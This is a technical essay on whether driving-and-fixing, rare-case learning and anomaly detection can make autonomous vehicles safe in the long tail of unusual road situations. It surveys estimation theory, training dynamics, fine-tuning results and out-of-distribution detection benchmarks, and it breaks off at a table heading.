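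In this construction, an estimate between the two values would be off by only about a sixth, so the theorem rules out ever-increasing precision but not rough estimates. Good-Turing has larger errors than that on the plain geometric distribution. The number of kinds that appear exactly once averages about 1.4, however long the log becomes. In roughly 19% of logs, no kind appears exactly once, so Good-Turing gives an estimate of zero even though the true value is above zero.

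Heavy tails remove this difficulty because they keep producing kinds that appear only once. With β = 1.25, a log of 10,000 observations contains about 1,700 of them, enough that chance has little effect on the count. Ayed and colleagues show that the relative error of Good-Turing then shrinks like n^(−1/(2β)), apart from a slowly changing factor, and that no estimator can improve on this rate for all power-law tails. The estimate is therefore most dependable where a lot remains unseen. Mossel and Ohannessian call heavy tails both necessary and sufficient for estimating the probability of rare events, but they also show that one can estimate the unseen mass of a light tail known to be exactly geometric by fitting its single parameter. So an engineer needs some assumption about the tail, though not necessarily that it is heavy.

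Even an accurate total does not show what the unseen kinds are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that most results in this field apply only to the combined probability of all unobserved outcomes, not to the probability of each one. The company with the invented log knows that about 300 of its next 1,000 surprises will be new, but it can't write a test for any of them and doesn't know how dangerous they will be. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each kind's probability by a weight for its harm, but someone would have to choose weights for kinds that nobody has described. The total is more useful for deciding whether to remove the test driver or open in another city.

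### Driving, failing and fixing

Koopman argued in 2018 that driving until something goes wrong, repairing it and driving on may do almost nothing to shrink the unseen mass. To show why, he compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and a company tests for a billion miles and repairs whatever it finds.

In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, each kind occurs once per 100 million miles. Each turns up about ten times on average during the test, and there is a 99.5% chance that every kind appears at least once. If the repairs work, the cars are then almost free of surprises. In the world with 100,000 kinds, each occurs once per 100 billion miles. The company again meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are different kinds, and together they cover only 1% of the total. Repairing them increases the distance between surprises from 1 million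 miles to only 1.01 million. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing, some 400 times the 170 million miles Waymo has driven with only riders aboard.

Koopman calls this limit the "heavy tail testing ceiling". Zipf distributions give results between those of his two worlds. If the same billion miles of testing reveal the same 1,000 surprises, the repairs leave 2.2% of the original risk when β = 2, or one surprise per 46 million miles. When β = 1.25, they leave 27%, or one per 3.7 million miles, and a second billion miles of testing would improve that only to one per 4.2 million. A company in such a world would see rapid early progress and might easily expect it to continue.

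The company can use Good-Turing estimation to distinguish Koopman's two scenarios long before the test ends. After 100 million miles, it will have met about 100 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, around 37 of those would be of a kind seen only once, but if there are 100,000 kinds, nearly all of them would be. The company can therefore estimate how much its repairs are likely to achieve, if it logs every surprise and sorts them sensibly by kind.

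### Correlated surprises and a changing world

Koopman's arithmetic treats surprises as independent. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that they may instead cluster by date, weather, place or public event. For example, ten robotaxis may encounter the same burst water main in one evening. If the company logs ten surprises, it counts a kind of surprise that has occurred once as a recurring one, and the Good-Turing estimate comes out too low. Counting the burst main as one event avoids this error.

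Clustering also increases the harm done before a repair. The calculation above assumes that each kind causes trouble only once before engineers remove it. If hundreds of cars meet the same new situation within an hour, the repair comes too late for most of them. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* compares this to a "zero day", a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix. The danger grows with fleet size, since a larger fleet has more identical cars on the road when the situation first arises.

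The calculation also assumes that the world doesn't change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. Suppose that the world with 100 kinds gains five new kinds a year, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and that the fleet drives 100 million miles a year. Each new kind takes a year on average to appear, so about five are unseen at any time. The fleet will then meet a new kind every 20 million miles on average, however many years the company spends on repairs. A fleet ten times larger would find each new kind ten times sooner and go 200 million miles between surprises. But it would still have five surprises a year, because it would meet each of the five new kinds for the first time.

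Lorenzo Strigini defends calculations that ignore such changes. Strigini (2025) explains that a well-known estimate of the test mileage needed to prove a low accident rate assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Strigini accepts in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that these assumptions are normally wrong, but argues that if a safety claim fails even under the best possible conditions, the people making it are too optimistic. The same reasoning applies to Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds, where repair fails even though nothing changes and a steady supply of new kinds would make matters worse.

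### Whether one repair cures many cases

The argument depends mostly on the remaining assumption, that each repair fixes only the kind of failure it targets. Wentworth also relies on this assumption in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth imagines a fire insurer with $2.5 million in monthly revenue. Claims of about N million dollars arrive once every N^1.5 months, so a $5 million claim arrives about once a year and a $25 million claim about once a decade. The insurer learns to prevent the yearly fires and then the once-a-decade ones, until it has eliminated 95% of fires. Wentworth concludes that its expected loss is still infinite, because the very largest fires were always the problem.

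The numbers do not support this. If claims of N million dollars or more come once every N^1.5 months, for N of 1 and above, the average cost is a finite $3 million a month. Preventing every claim between $5 million and $25 million would lower it to about $2.3 million, and the insurer would make a profit. An infinite average needs a heavier tail, such as claims of N million or more once every N months. A commenter raised a different objection, that no insurer can owe more than the value of everything it insures.

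Wentworth accepted that damage has a limit, but replied that long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. This shifts the argument from how much harm one event can do to how many kinds of rare event there are. In the essay's other example, which illustrates the second point, a car has 100 subsystems, and any six of them may interact to cause a failure. Wentworth counts 100⁶ possibilities, or a trillion. This counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still too many faults for anyone to repair one at a time.

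One commenter answered that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real failures are more like a car mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one than like six subsystems interacting. The objection is sound because counting combinations doesn't show how probable they are, and a billion possible failures could together occur less often than one common mistake.

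In another exchange, about ordinary software, a commenter said that the big technology companies build extremely complex programs by fixing problems as they come up. Wentworth agreed, but added that those programs are full of bugs, and that the companies would not have survived if one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. The commenter replied that a product's failure rate has to fall below some threshold, not to zero, and that in some fields testing and repair can achieve this. Koopman took a similar view in 2026, writing that the question had always been whether companies could catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not whether they could catch every one. He thought catching enough was easily a decade away, if possible at all.

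Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes is some evidence for the commenters' view, since it would be hard to explain if repair never made a noticeable difference. But the rate doesn't isolate the effect of repair, because Waymo also limits where its cars drive and has people who can advise them.

The commenters' most important reply was that a system which generalises well would also handle the tail well, or at least learn from it quickly. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and fixing one member fixes its whole family. The company then has 100 things to fix, each of which turns up once per 100 million miles, as in Koopman's easy world. With 1,000 families of 100, a billion miles of testing would leave 37% of the families untouched, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. Koopman never denied that generalisation could help, and he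 accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that working out whole classes of unusual situations from road data will help.

Companies now claim to repair failures in this broader way. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools, Meteor and Genario, that diagnose a rare failure and turn it into targeted training with the help of generative AI. In an interview with Tech Brew (2026), Carlson argued that end-to-end models give a car more reasoning and let it work through scenarios it has never met. Both sources describe what the methods should do, but neither measures how many other kinds of failure a typical repair fixes.

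A fix can also fail to eliminate even the type of failure it targets. Koopman warns that retraining may not work, especially in end-to-end systems, and cites Waymo's difficulties with school buses, which continued after an attempt to correct them with training. He speculates that they continued because it may be hard to identify which training data would change an unwanted behavior.

A company could measure how many other failures each repair fixes. In the invented log, 300 kinds of case have appeared once. Engineers could retrain the model on one of them and then test it in simulation on the other 299, which they would keep out of training. If dozens of those earlier failures disappeared, the families of related cases would be large, and further driving and fixing would reduce failures quickly. If only the repaired case improved, the company would be close to the scenario in which a billion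 miles of testing gains 1%.

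## Why cases seen only a few times are learned poorly

In the invented log of surprises, 300 of the 375 kinds appeared exactly once. The second premise is that perception models learn such kinds badly. There are two theoretical reasons to expect this: a single example is weak evidence of how often its kind will return, and common examples can outweigh rare ones during training. Both reasons depend on assumptions that may not hold for large pretrained models, and in experiments from 2026, a few thousand well-chosen scenes produced big improvements.

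### Learning from one example

A class such as "pedestrian" contains many kinds of example, most of them uncommon. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls these kinds subpopulations and asks what a good learner should do with the ones it has seen only once. In the simplest version of the paper's model, every kind has one correct label, which the learner cannot work out without an example of that kind. The learner also does not know in advance which kinds are common.

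Suppose a robotaxi company's data include one picture of a person on a unicycle and one of a person in a dinosaur costume. The cars may meet unicyclists every few months and never meet the costume again, but one picture of each does not reveal which is which. A learner that ignores both pictures will go on failing on unicyclists. A learner that memorises both wastes some effort on the costume. Feldman proves that memorising is the better policy when kinds with a probability of around 1/n, in a dataset of n examples, carry substantial weight together. In the form that matters here, the theorem is

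expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of once-seen kinds that the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected probability of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Apart from a slight smoothing of the frequencies,

τ = Σ pᵢ² (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) / Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The proof assumes that a kind's frequency is independent of its label. Each once-seen kind that the model gets wrong therefore adds τ to the expected error, regardless of which kinds it gets wrong.

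Feldman calculates this for a Zipf distribution with β = 1, 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples, or some 8,500, are the only example of their kind. τ is 0.47/n, so each of these kinds would appear 0.47 times on average in another 50,000 situations. If there are ten equally likely labels, a model that does not fit these examples will still guess one in ten correctly, so its error is about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9). The lowest possible error is about 15%, because kinds absent from the sample also make up 17% of new situations, and even the best learner can only guess their labels.

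The theorem implies that anything that keeps a model from memorising isolated examples will raise its error, mostly on rare kinds. It doesn't show that models must do badly on rare kinds they have seen, because in this theoretical model a single example is enough to learn a kind perfectly.

Real images complicate this, since no two pictures of a unicyclist are the same. Memorising one picture helps only if it changes the model's answer on others of the same kind. Feldman proves that this happens for some simple learners under suitable conditions, and argues that deep networks probably behave the same way. He and Chiyuan Zhang later looked for training images that a network classified correctly only when trained on them. Removing these images from the training set lowered accuracy on new ones. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one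 in the test set, where removing the training image made the network much less likely to classify the test image correctly.

A learner that memorises isolated examples will also memorise mistakes. If someone has labelled a postbox as a pedestrian, and the data contains no similar postbox, the wrong label looks just like a rare but correct one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, complain that researchers often confuse rare classes, such as ambulances, with unusual members of common classes, such as a pedestrian lying in the road, and with labelling errors. Methods that suppress the errors tend to discard the unusual pedestrians as well.

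### Shrinking a model to fit on board

A robot's computer has limited power and must finish processing one camera frame before many more arrive, so engineers often compress a network by removing parameters or storing them less precisely. Feldman's argument suggests that this will reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of example. Parameters that capture a pattern shared by thousands of cars help the network recognise many of them, while parameters that fit one isolated example may be useful for nothing else. A training method that must limit the network's capacity will therefore lose accuracy on isolated examples first.

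Feldman offers this as an explanation for why, in experiments by Hooker and colleagues among others, limiting memorisation reduced accuracy more for the less frequent groups in a dataset. The clearest figures he quotes come from private training, a method that stops any single example from having much influence on the model. It lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. A separate study found that the examples private models got wrong were mostly outliers or unusual specimens, such as an oddly written 3.

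These numbers come from private training on digits, so they do not predict how much a compressed pedestrian detector would lose on street scenes. That loss would be hard to see in an overall score, as the weak night-time results in nuScenes were.

### How common examples drown out rare ones

Feldman's learner gets an example right after seeing it once, but neural networks learn by many small adjustments, most of which come from common examples. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) estimate how long a rare case takes to learn under these conditions. They lead Mobileye, which sells an alternative to the pure end-to-end learning their essay warns against.

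They consider stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network after each example or small batch. In their artificial dataset, 90% of examples belong to one common type that has two equally good answers, and each example is labeled with one of them at random. A driver who could pass an obstacle on either side faces a similar choice. The other 10% consists of many rare cases, each with a single correct answer, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

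Take a rare case with probability p, and suppose that learning it requires one particular quantity in the network to grow.

1. In T training steps the case appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the quantity the same way, so the signal is proportional to pT.
2. Nearly all the other steps push it up or down at random. Random pushes partly cancel, and after T of them the net movement is proportional to √T.
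3. These pushes are spread over d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of each affects this quantity. The noise is therefore proportional to √(T/d).
4. The network learns the case reliably once the signal is at least as large as the noise, so pT ≥ √(T/d), which gives

T ≥ 1 / (d p²)

If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, T must reach a billion, by which point the rare case will have appeared about 1,000 times. If p is one in ten million, T must reach 100 billion, and the case will have appeared 10,000 times. A rarer case therefore takes longer to appear and also has to appear more times.

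The number of appearances needed is 1/(dp), so it depends heavily on d. If d were one million, the one-in-a-million case would need to appear only once. In the artificial dataset, d is the number of values in each input, but it is unclear what would correspond to d in a real driving network.

The derivation also keeps the noise at full strength throughout. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, however, the network's units for rare cases stay off when a common example comes in, and they receive no updates while off. The noise should therefore fade as those units specialise. The essay goes too far in calling the slow progress an information-theoretic limit. Where the limit holds, it comes from the training method, because a program that stored every example and copied the label of the closest match would learn each rare case in this dataset from one appearance.

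For perception, the bound's most important assumption is that common examples have several right answers. This is true of steering, because there are several safe ways to drive past a stroller, but the stroller has only one correct label. The bound is therefore a better argument against learning to steer purely by copying drivers than against learning to recognise objects from labelled boxes.

### From one case to the whole tail

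The same reasoning gives a rate for the error as a whole. For a Zipf distribution with β above 1, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua find that

error ∝ T^(−(β − 1)/(2β))

The exponent for this error is half the one for the unseen mass. With β = 1.25, halving the unseen mass takes 32 times as much data, but halving this error takes 1,024 times as much. With β = 2, the factors are 4 and 16.

They see support for the theory in the training of language models. The theory's exponent is 0.1 when β = 1.25. They mistakenly attribute an exponent below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law", Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula for how a language model's loss falls as data grows. The Chinchilla paper's exponent for data is about 0.28, and it applies only to the part of the loss above a fixed minimum. An exponent just below 0.1 comes from an earlier paper by Kaplan and colleagues (2020). A hundredfold reduction takes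 10²⁰ times as much data with an exponent of 0.1 but about 14 million times as much with 0.28. The theory can match any exponent between 0 and 0.5 with a suitable β, so matching one is weak evidence for it.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng prove a related result in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. At each step, training estimates the gradient from a random batch of data. Suppose that only safety-critical examples, a fraction P of the total, carry useful information, and that the rest contribute nothing on average but still vary at random. The variance of the estimate is then at least 1/P times what it would be if the ordinary examples' contributions were set to zero. If one example in a million is safety-critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential only because they measure rarity by the logarithm of 1/P.

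Liu and Feng's proof assumes that ordinary examples produce gradients as large as critical ones do, which they expect to be roughly true at the start of training. Once a network has learned the ordinary examples well, it gets only small gradients from them, so the curse of rarity should weaken, unless those examples have several right answers, as in Mobileye's dataset. Liu and Feng also point out, independently of the theorem, that a car records fewer dangerous events as it becomes safer, so each improvement leaves less data for the next.

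### Whether a better optimiser helps

Engineers seldom train large networks with plain gradient descent. A common choice is Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter and takes relatively larger steps where gradients are small. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show why this could matter for rare classes. In a simplified problem where each class has its own parameter, the error that remains after t steps of gradient descent is

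(1 − λπ)^t

where λ is the learning rate and π is the frequency of the class. The most common class limits how large λ can be. Even if λ is large enough to learn that class in one step, a class a thousand times rarer still has 37% of its error left after a thousand steps. Adam's steps hardly depend on π, so it makes similar progress on both.

To test this on images, Kunstner and colleagues started with about 5,000 pictures of each handwritten digit. They added roughly 10,000 new classes of five pictures each by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner, so half the data belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. A similar gap appeared on photographs of everyday objects when the class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with β = 1, but not when the classes were equally common. These experiments measured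 only how well the networks fitted their training examples, not whether they recognised new ones.

Kunstner and colleagues note that even when some classes are rare, gradient descent can learn every class quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common. Rare things that resemble common ones are therefore likely to be the slowest to learn.

Adam's advantage may not extend to the distributions in Mobileye's analysis. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) compares gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, on a simple model that predicts the next word. With β = 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs for an accurate result grows almost in proportion to the number of words, while the number sign descent needs grows only with the square root. With β above 1, which Mobileye's formula requires,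 sign descent scales worse than gradient descent. The analysis also leaves out random noise. Adam enlarges a parameter's signal and its noise together, so there is no obvious reason it would improve the ratio between them.

The optimiser affects how much a network learns from rare examples. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), a newer optimiser called Muon matched Adam on common items in a question-answering task and did substantially better on rare ones. The data were the same for both, so part of Adam's weakness on rare items came from the training method.

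### Tests on unusual driving scenes

In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on unusual driving scenes. They asked 16,437 questions about clips they had held back from training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, correctly answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the geometry of the scene and 55% of those about driving decisions. When it had to give a number, such as a distance, its answer was within the allowed tolerance only 3.9% of the time. It located objects correctly in 2.4% of cases.

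Training on clips of the same type raised the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, from 41% to 92% on the geometry choices, from 2.8% to 37% on numbers and from 0.1% to 46% on locations. Some of this improvement must come from learning the conventions of the test, such as how it measures coordinates. But even after training, almost none of the predicted paths of other road users stayed within a metre of the real path on average over five seconds.

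These scores do not measure how much worse the models do on rare scenes than on ordinary ones, because the test has no matching set of ordinary scenes. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of their own driving model on the unusual clips. The one trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark of more routine driving, scored 52.6 out of 100, and the one trained on unusual clips scored 65.0. But a model trained on unusual clips also did worse on NAVSIM than one trained on NAVSIM, so at least part of the gap probably comes from differences between the datasets other than rarity, such as their cameras.

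Ghosh and colleagues tested planners in simulated roadworks. They gave each planner a map and the positions of all road users, so the planners did not have to recognise anything. They kept only scenes where the human driver's path had scored above 90 out of 100 under a slightly more lenient rule. Three learned planners, trained on a million ordinary driving scenarios, scored 18, 24 and 33. A planner with hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. Removing the moving traffic barely changed the scores, which suggests that the layout of the roadworks was the main difficulty. Learned planners can thus fail in rare situations even when perception is perfect. The rule-based planner also scored low, so learning is not the only cause.

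### What each remedy gains

The simplest remedy is to give rare examples more weight or show them more often. Under the signal-to-noise bound, raising a case's share of the training data from one in a million to one in 10,000 would cut the required steps from a billion to 100,000. Kunstner and colleagues confirmed that extra weight on rare classes can help gradient descent. However, showing the same five photographs of an ambulance a thousand times adds no new views. Liu and Feng report that rebalancing methods usually work when common classes outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to one, but that the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to one.

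*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a more elaborate method that predicts the paths of other road users and concentrates training on difficult cases. It selects these by prediction error, collision risk and complexity of movement, because a manoeuvre's rarity may not match how hard it is to predict or how dangerous it is.

Other researchers add training data. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a camera-based planner on 3,732 real scenes of roadworks. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from ordinary dashcam videos of unusual events, which show only the view ahead, and used a video generator to add the side and rear views. They then fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, and ran it in a simulator. Huang and colleagues added written explanations of each scene to the training data and, in a separate test, had the model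 write out its reasoning before choosing a path.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training focused on difficult paths (Rao and colleagues) | Prediction error on the hardest 1% of cases | Best earlier method | Up to 28.8% lower |
| Real scenes of roadworks (Ghosh and colleagues) | Average error of the planned path over 4 seconds | 1.39 m | 0.81 m |
| Real multi-camera recordings of unusual events (Liu and colleagues) | Simulator score | 0.716 | 0.764 |
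| Unusual events with generated side views (Liu and colleagues) | Simulator score | 0.716 | 0.748 |
| Written explanations during training (Huang and colleagues) | Planning score out of 100 | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| Written reasoning while driving (Huang and colleagues) | Planning score out of 100 | 70.9 | 70.2 |

The largest improvement here from real examples is for roadworks, and it carried over between places. Training on scenes from Los Angeles alone gave about four fifths of the improvement from training on all 17 cities in the same collection, and it helped in 15 of the 16 other cities. Roadworks look like one large family of cases, in the sense used in the earlier argument about repairs. However, some of the gain may have come from the planner adapting to the new cameras, because it had never trained on dashcam footage.

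In OpenLongTail's main result, the simulator score rose from 0.534 to 0.748. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen drives produced most of that gain, raising the score to 0.716, and adding unusual events with generated views contributed the last 0.032. Adding these events also cut collisions from 11.1% to zero, but these percentages are consistent with a sample of about 18 events, so the drop may represent only two crashes. The generated views did nearly as well as real multi-camera recordings, which is useful because dashcam videos are plentiful. The method still needs a real video of each unusual event to start from.

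Mobileye's proposal goes further in choosing what to train on. In *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), the example is a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road. Because training on an average gives such a scene almost no weight, they would instead minimise the average loss within the worst scenario:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the maximum over scenarios s of (average loss on variations of s)

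Focusing training on the worst scenario rather than the worst single example keeps one mislabelled frame from dominating it. Mobileye's Meteor tool looks for such scenarios by analysing the model's failures. It might, for instance, produce the hypothesis that a detector misses people whose legs are hidden, then search for more pictures matching descriptions such as "feet hidden by car hood" and check whether the detector fails on those too. If it does, the pictures go into training, along with generated ones where real footage runs out. The essay gives no measured improvement. Because Meteor starts from failures on recorded training data, it is better suited to kinds of scenario that have appeared once than to those that have never appeared.

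### The case for pretraining

The strongest objection to the second premise is that a robot no longer has to learn everything from robot data. A vision-language model has already trained on a huge collection of images and text. Mattresses, wheelchairs, ladders and loose dogs are rare on roads but common in photographs. Feldman's theorem assumes that a learner can't label a kind without an example of it, but a pretrained model often can. The signal-to-noise bound describes a network that learns its response to each rare case from scratch, but a pretrained model may need only a small adjustment.

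Fine-tuning results support this view. Ghosh and colleagues cut the planner's error by about 40% with only 3,732 scenes, and Huang and colleagues more than doubled Qwen's score on the geometry questions with 17,000 training clips. Neither model seems to have needed a billion steps for each rare case. Liu and Feng also argue from human drivers, who typically learn with less than a hundred hours of training. People can do this because they already have years of experience of seeing and moving around before their first lesson, which is roughly what pretraining is supposed to supply.

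But both groups had to collect examples of the situations they wanted to improve. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained planner did poorly in roadworks, and Gemini could often pick the right description of a scene but not locate the objects in it. Web photographs rarely come with exact distances, and there is no comparable collection of lidar or radar recordings. Some things are also rare on the web. Muon's advantage over Adam was largest on uncommon items, so a standard optimiser like Adam may leave a pretrained model weak on things that few people photograph or write about.

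Reasoning about a scene while driving has not helped much so far. In Huang and colleagues' test, it lowered the score slightly and raised the time per decision from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 24 metres in 1.7 seconds. Ghosh and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, planners that reasoned performed almost the same as one that answered directly. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) avoids the delay in its experiments by having a large model describe the hazards in each scene beforehand for a smaller planner to use. On the road, the large model would run in the cloud and would have to deliver its descriptions in time.

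The explanations did help when Huang and colleagues used them only in training, where they added no delay on the road. This suggests that a large model may be most useful as a teacher for a smaller one, although the smaller model has less capacity for isolated examples. A robot does not have to depend on pretraining for distances, since lidar measures them directly.

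## Why a model seldom notices that an input is unfamiliar

The third premise is that a model's output seldom shows that the input was unfamiliar. This is largely true of models' confidence scores. Engineers can add separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs, and some do well on benchmarks, but unfamiliar inputs are so uncommon that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. The premise matters less for solid obstacles, because a robot can steer around an object without knowing what it is.

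### Where a confidence score comes from

A classifier computes a raw score for every label on a fixed list. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities:

confidence in label k = exp(score of k) / (sum of exp(score) over all labels)

Suppose a model's list of labels is "car", "pedestrian" and "traffic cone", and a picture of a mattress produces raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities, giving "car" 98%. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, and the list has no entry for "none of these". Softmax also uses only the differences between scores. If the mattress scored −4, −8 and −9, which might indicate that it resembled nothing on the list, "car" would still get 98%.

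Training pushes a model's confidence up. With the usual loss function, raising its confidence from 95% to 99% on a correctly labelled car cuts the loss on that example from 0.05 to 0.01. If the training data contain no mattresses, nothing in training lowers the model's confidence when one appears.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its answers with 90% confidence are correct. Engineers can calibrate a model on test data, but Sinha and colleagues warn that calibration is hard to maintain when conditions change, and that softmax scores are often high for wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. Calibration also describes only average accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a million answers with 99% confidence, about 10,000 will be wrong, and those could include every answer about a rare object, such as a mattress.

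A model's confidence can even grow as inputs get farther from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof multiplies an input by a growing number. It works because such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

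1. Beyond some value of α, the input αx stays in one region for good. The raw score for label k is then αsₖ + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ are constants.
2. Unless the two largest slopes are equal, the label with the largest slope pulls ahead, and its lead over every other label eventually grows in proportion to α.
3. Softmax converts this lead into confidence. Against a single rival, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%, so the confidence approaches 100% as α grows.

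Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate a model, only delays this.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover camera images, because pixel values have a maximum and α cannot grow without limit. They therefore also measured confidence on real pictures. A network trained on ten kinds of small photograph had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those kinds and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which it had no label for. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the network further to give all ten labels equal confidence on random noise cut its average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but left it at 76% on photographs of other everyday things. The remedy thus failed on the unfamiliar pictures that looked most like the familiar ones. This is a concern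 on roads, where an unfamiliar object usually appears in a familiar street scene.

### Missed, mislabelled or misplaced

A perception model can fail on a stroller by drawing no box around it, by labelling it as a traffic cone, or by placing it two metres from its true position. A low label score can indicate only the wrong label. A missed stroller has no box, so it has no score, and the label score does not measure whether the position is right.

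Many researchers work with segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image or every point in a lidar scan. Even a missed object gets a label, perhaps "road", and a detector can check whether that label is doubtful. But the label often does not appear doubtful. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) placed objects such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads and recorded them with lidar. Their segmentation model labelled one chair as a vehicle with high certainty. They explain that unfamiliar objects frequently appear in familiar surroundings, which leads the model to assign familiar labels.

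### Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector flags an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. A variant uses the highest raw score instead, which would distinguish the mattress that scored 6 from the one that scored −4. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compared raw scores with a measure based on the probabilities. On one set of road obstacles, average precision was 60% for the raw scores and 37% for the probability-based measure, where 100% would mean perfectly separating unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones. On another set, both scored 43%.

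A second method measures distance in feature space. Features are the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Engineers record the features of many ordinary images and raise an alarm if a new image's features lie far from all of them. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies this idea with a large pretrained vision model and needs no examples of unfamiliar scenes. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) fits a probability distribution to the features of each known class and treats improbable features as suspicious. These methods can mistake rare inputs for unfamiliar ones. For example, an ambulance that the model recognises may still lie far from most of the training data.

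Another approach trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much their answers differ. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, and may disagree elsewhere. But because they learned from the same data, they can also all make the same mistake with high confidence.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. After training on ordinary scenes, it should rebuild an unusual one badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) trained autoencoders on about 126,000 images from ordinary drives and set the threshold at a level that only 5% of scores from ordinary driving should exceed.

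None of these methods helps much when every object is labelled correctly but the scene is still odd. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights, which a car's perception system correctly detected as traffic lights. It proposes converting the robot's observations into a written description at regular intervals and asking a language model whether anything in it could cause trouble.

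Newer monitors use vision-language models. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) had such a model predict what a car should do in a scene, then compared the prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of inappropriate actions and raised false alarms on 12% of appropriate ones. A simpler version that judged the video in one step caught 54% and raised them on 7%.

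In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), calibrating two models' alarms on earlier examples raised the share of unsafe simulated cases they flagged from about 5% to 90% for one model and from about 39% to 88% for the other. The method's statistical guarantee does not strictly apply, though, because successive video frames depend on one another.

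Engineers also train many of the strongest detectors on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects. They cut objects out of general photo collections, paste them into street scenes and teach the network to flag them. In a test by Shoeb and colleagues, this raised average precision on road obstacles from 43% to 82% and lowered accuracy on familiar classes by about two points. Shoeb and colleagues worry that such a network may overfit to the pasted objects. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that the network learns to react to unusual textures and so misses a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. They trained their own detector on over 6,000 street scenes in which they had moved familiar objects onto the road.

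### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

The usual safety measure on benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar objects is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. This is the share of familiar pixels or lidar points that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Fishyscapes and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) are two long-standing image benchmarks. For *DriveOSS*, a more recent lidar and camera benchmark, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded unfamiliar objects in sun, rain, snow and darkness.

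| Benchmark | Lowest false-positive rate in the comparison | Source |
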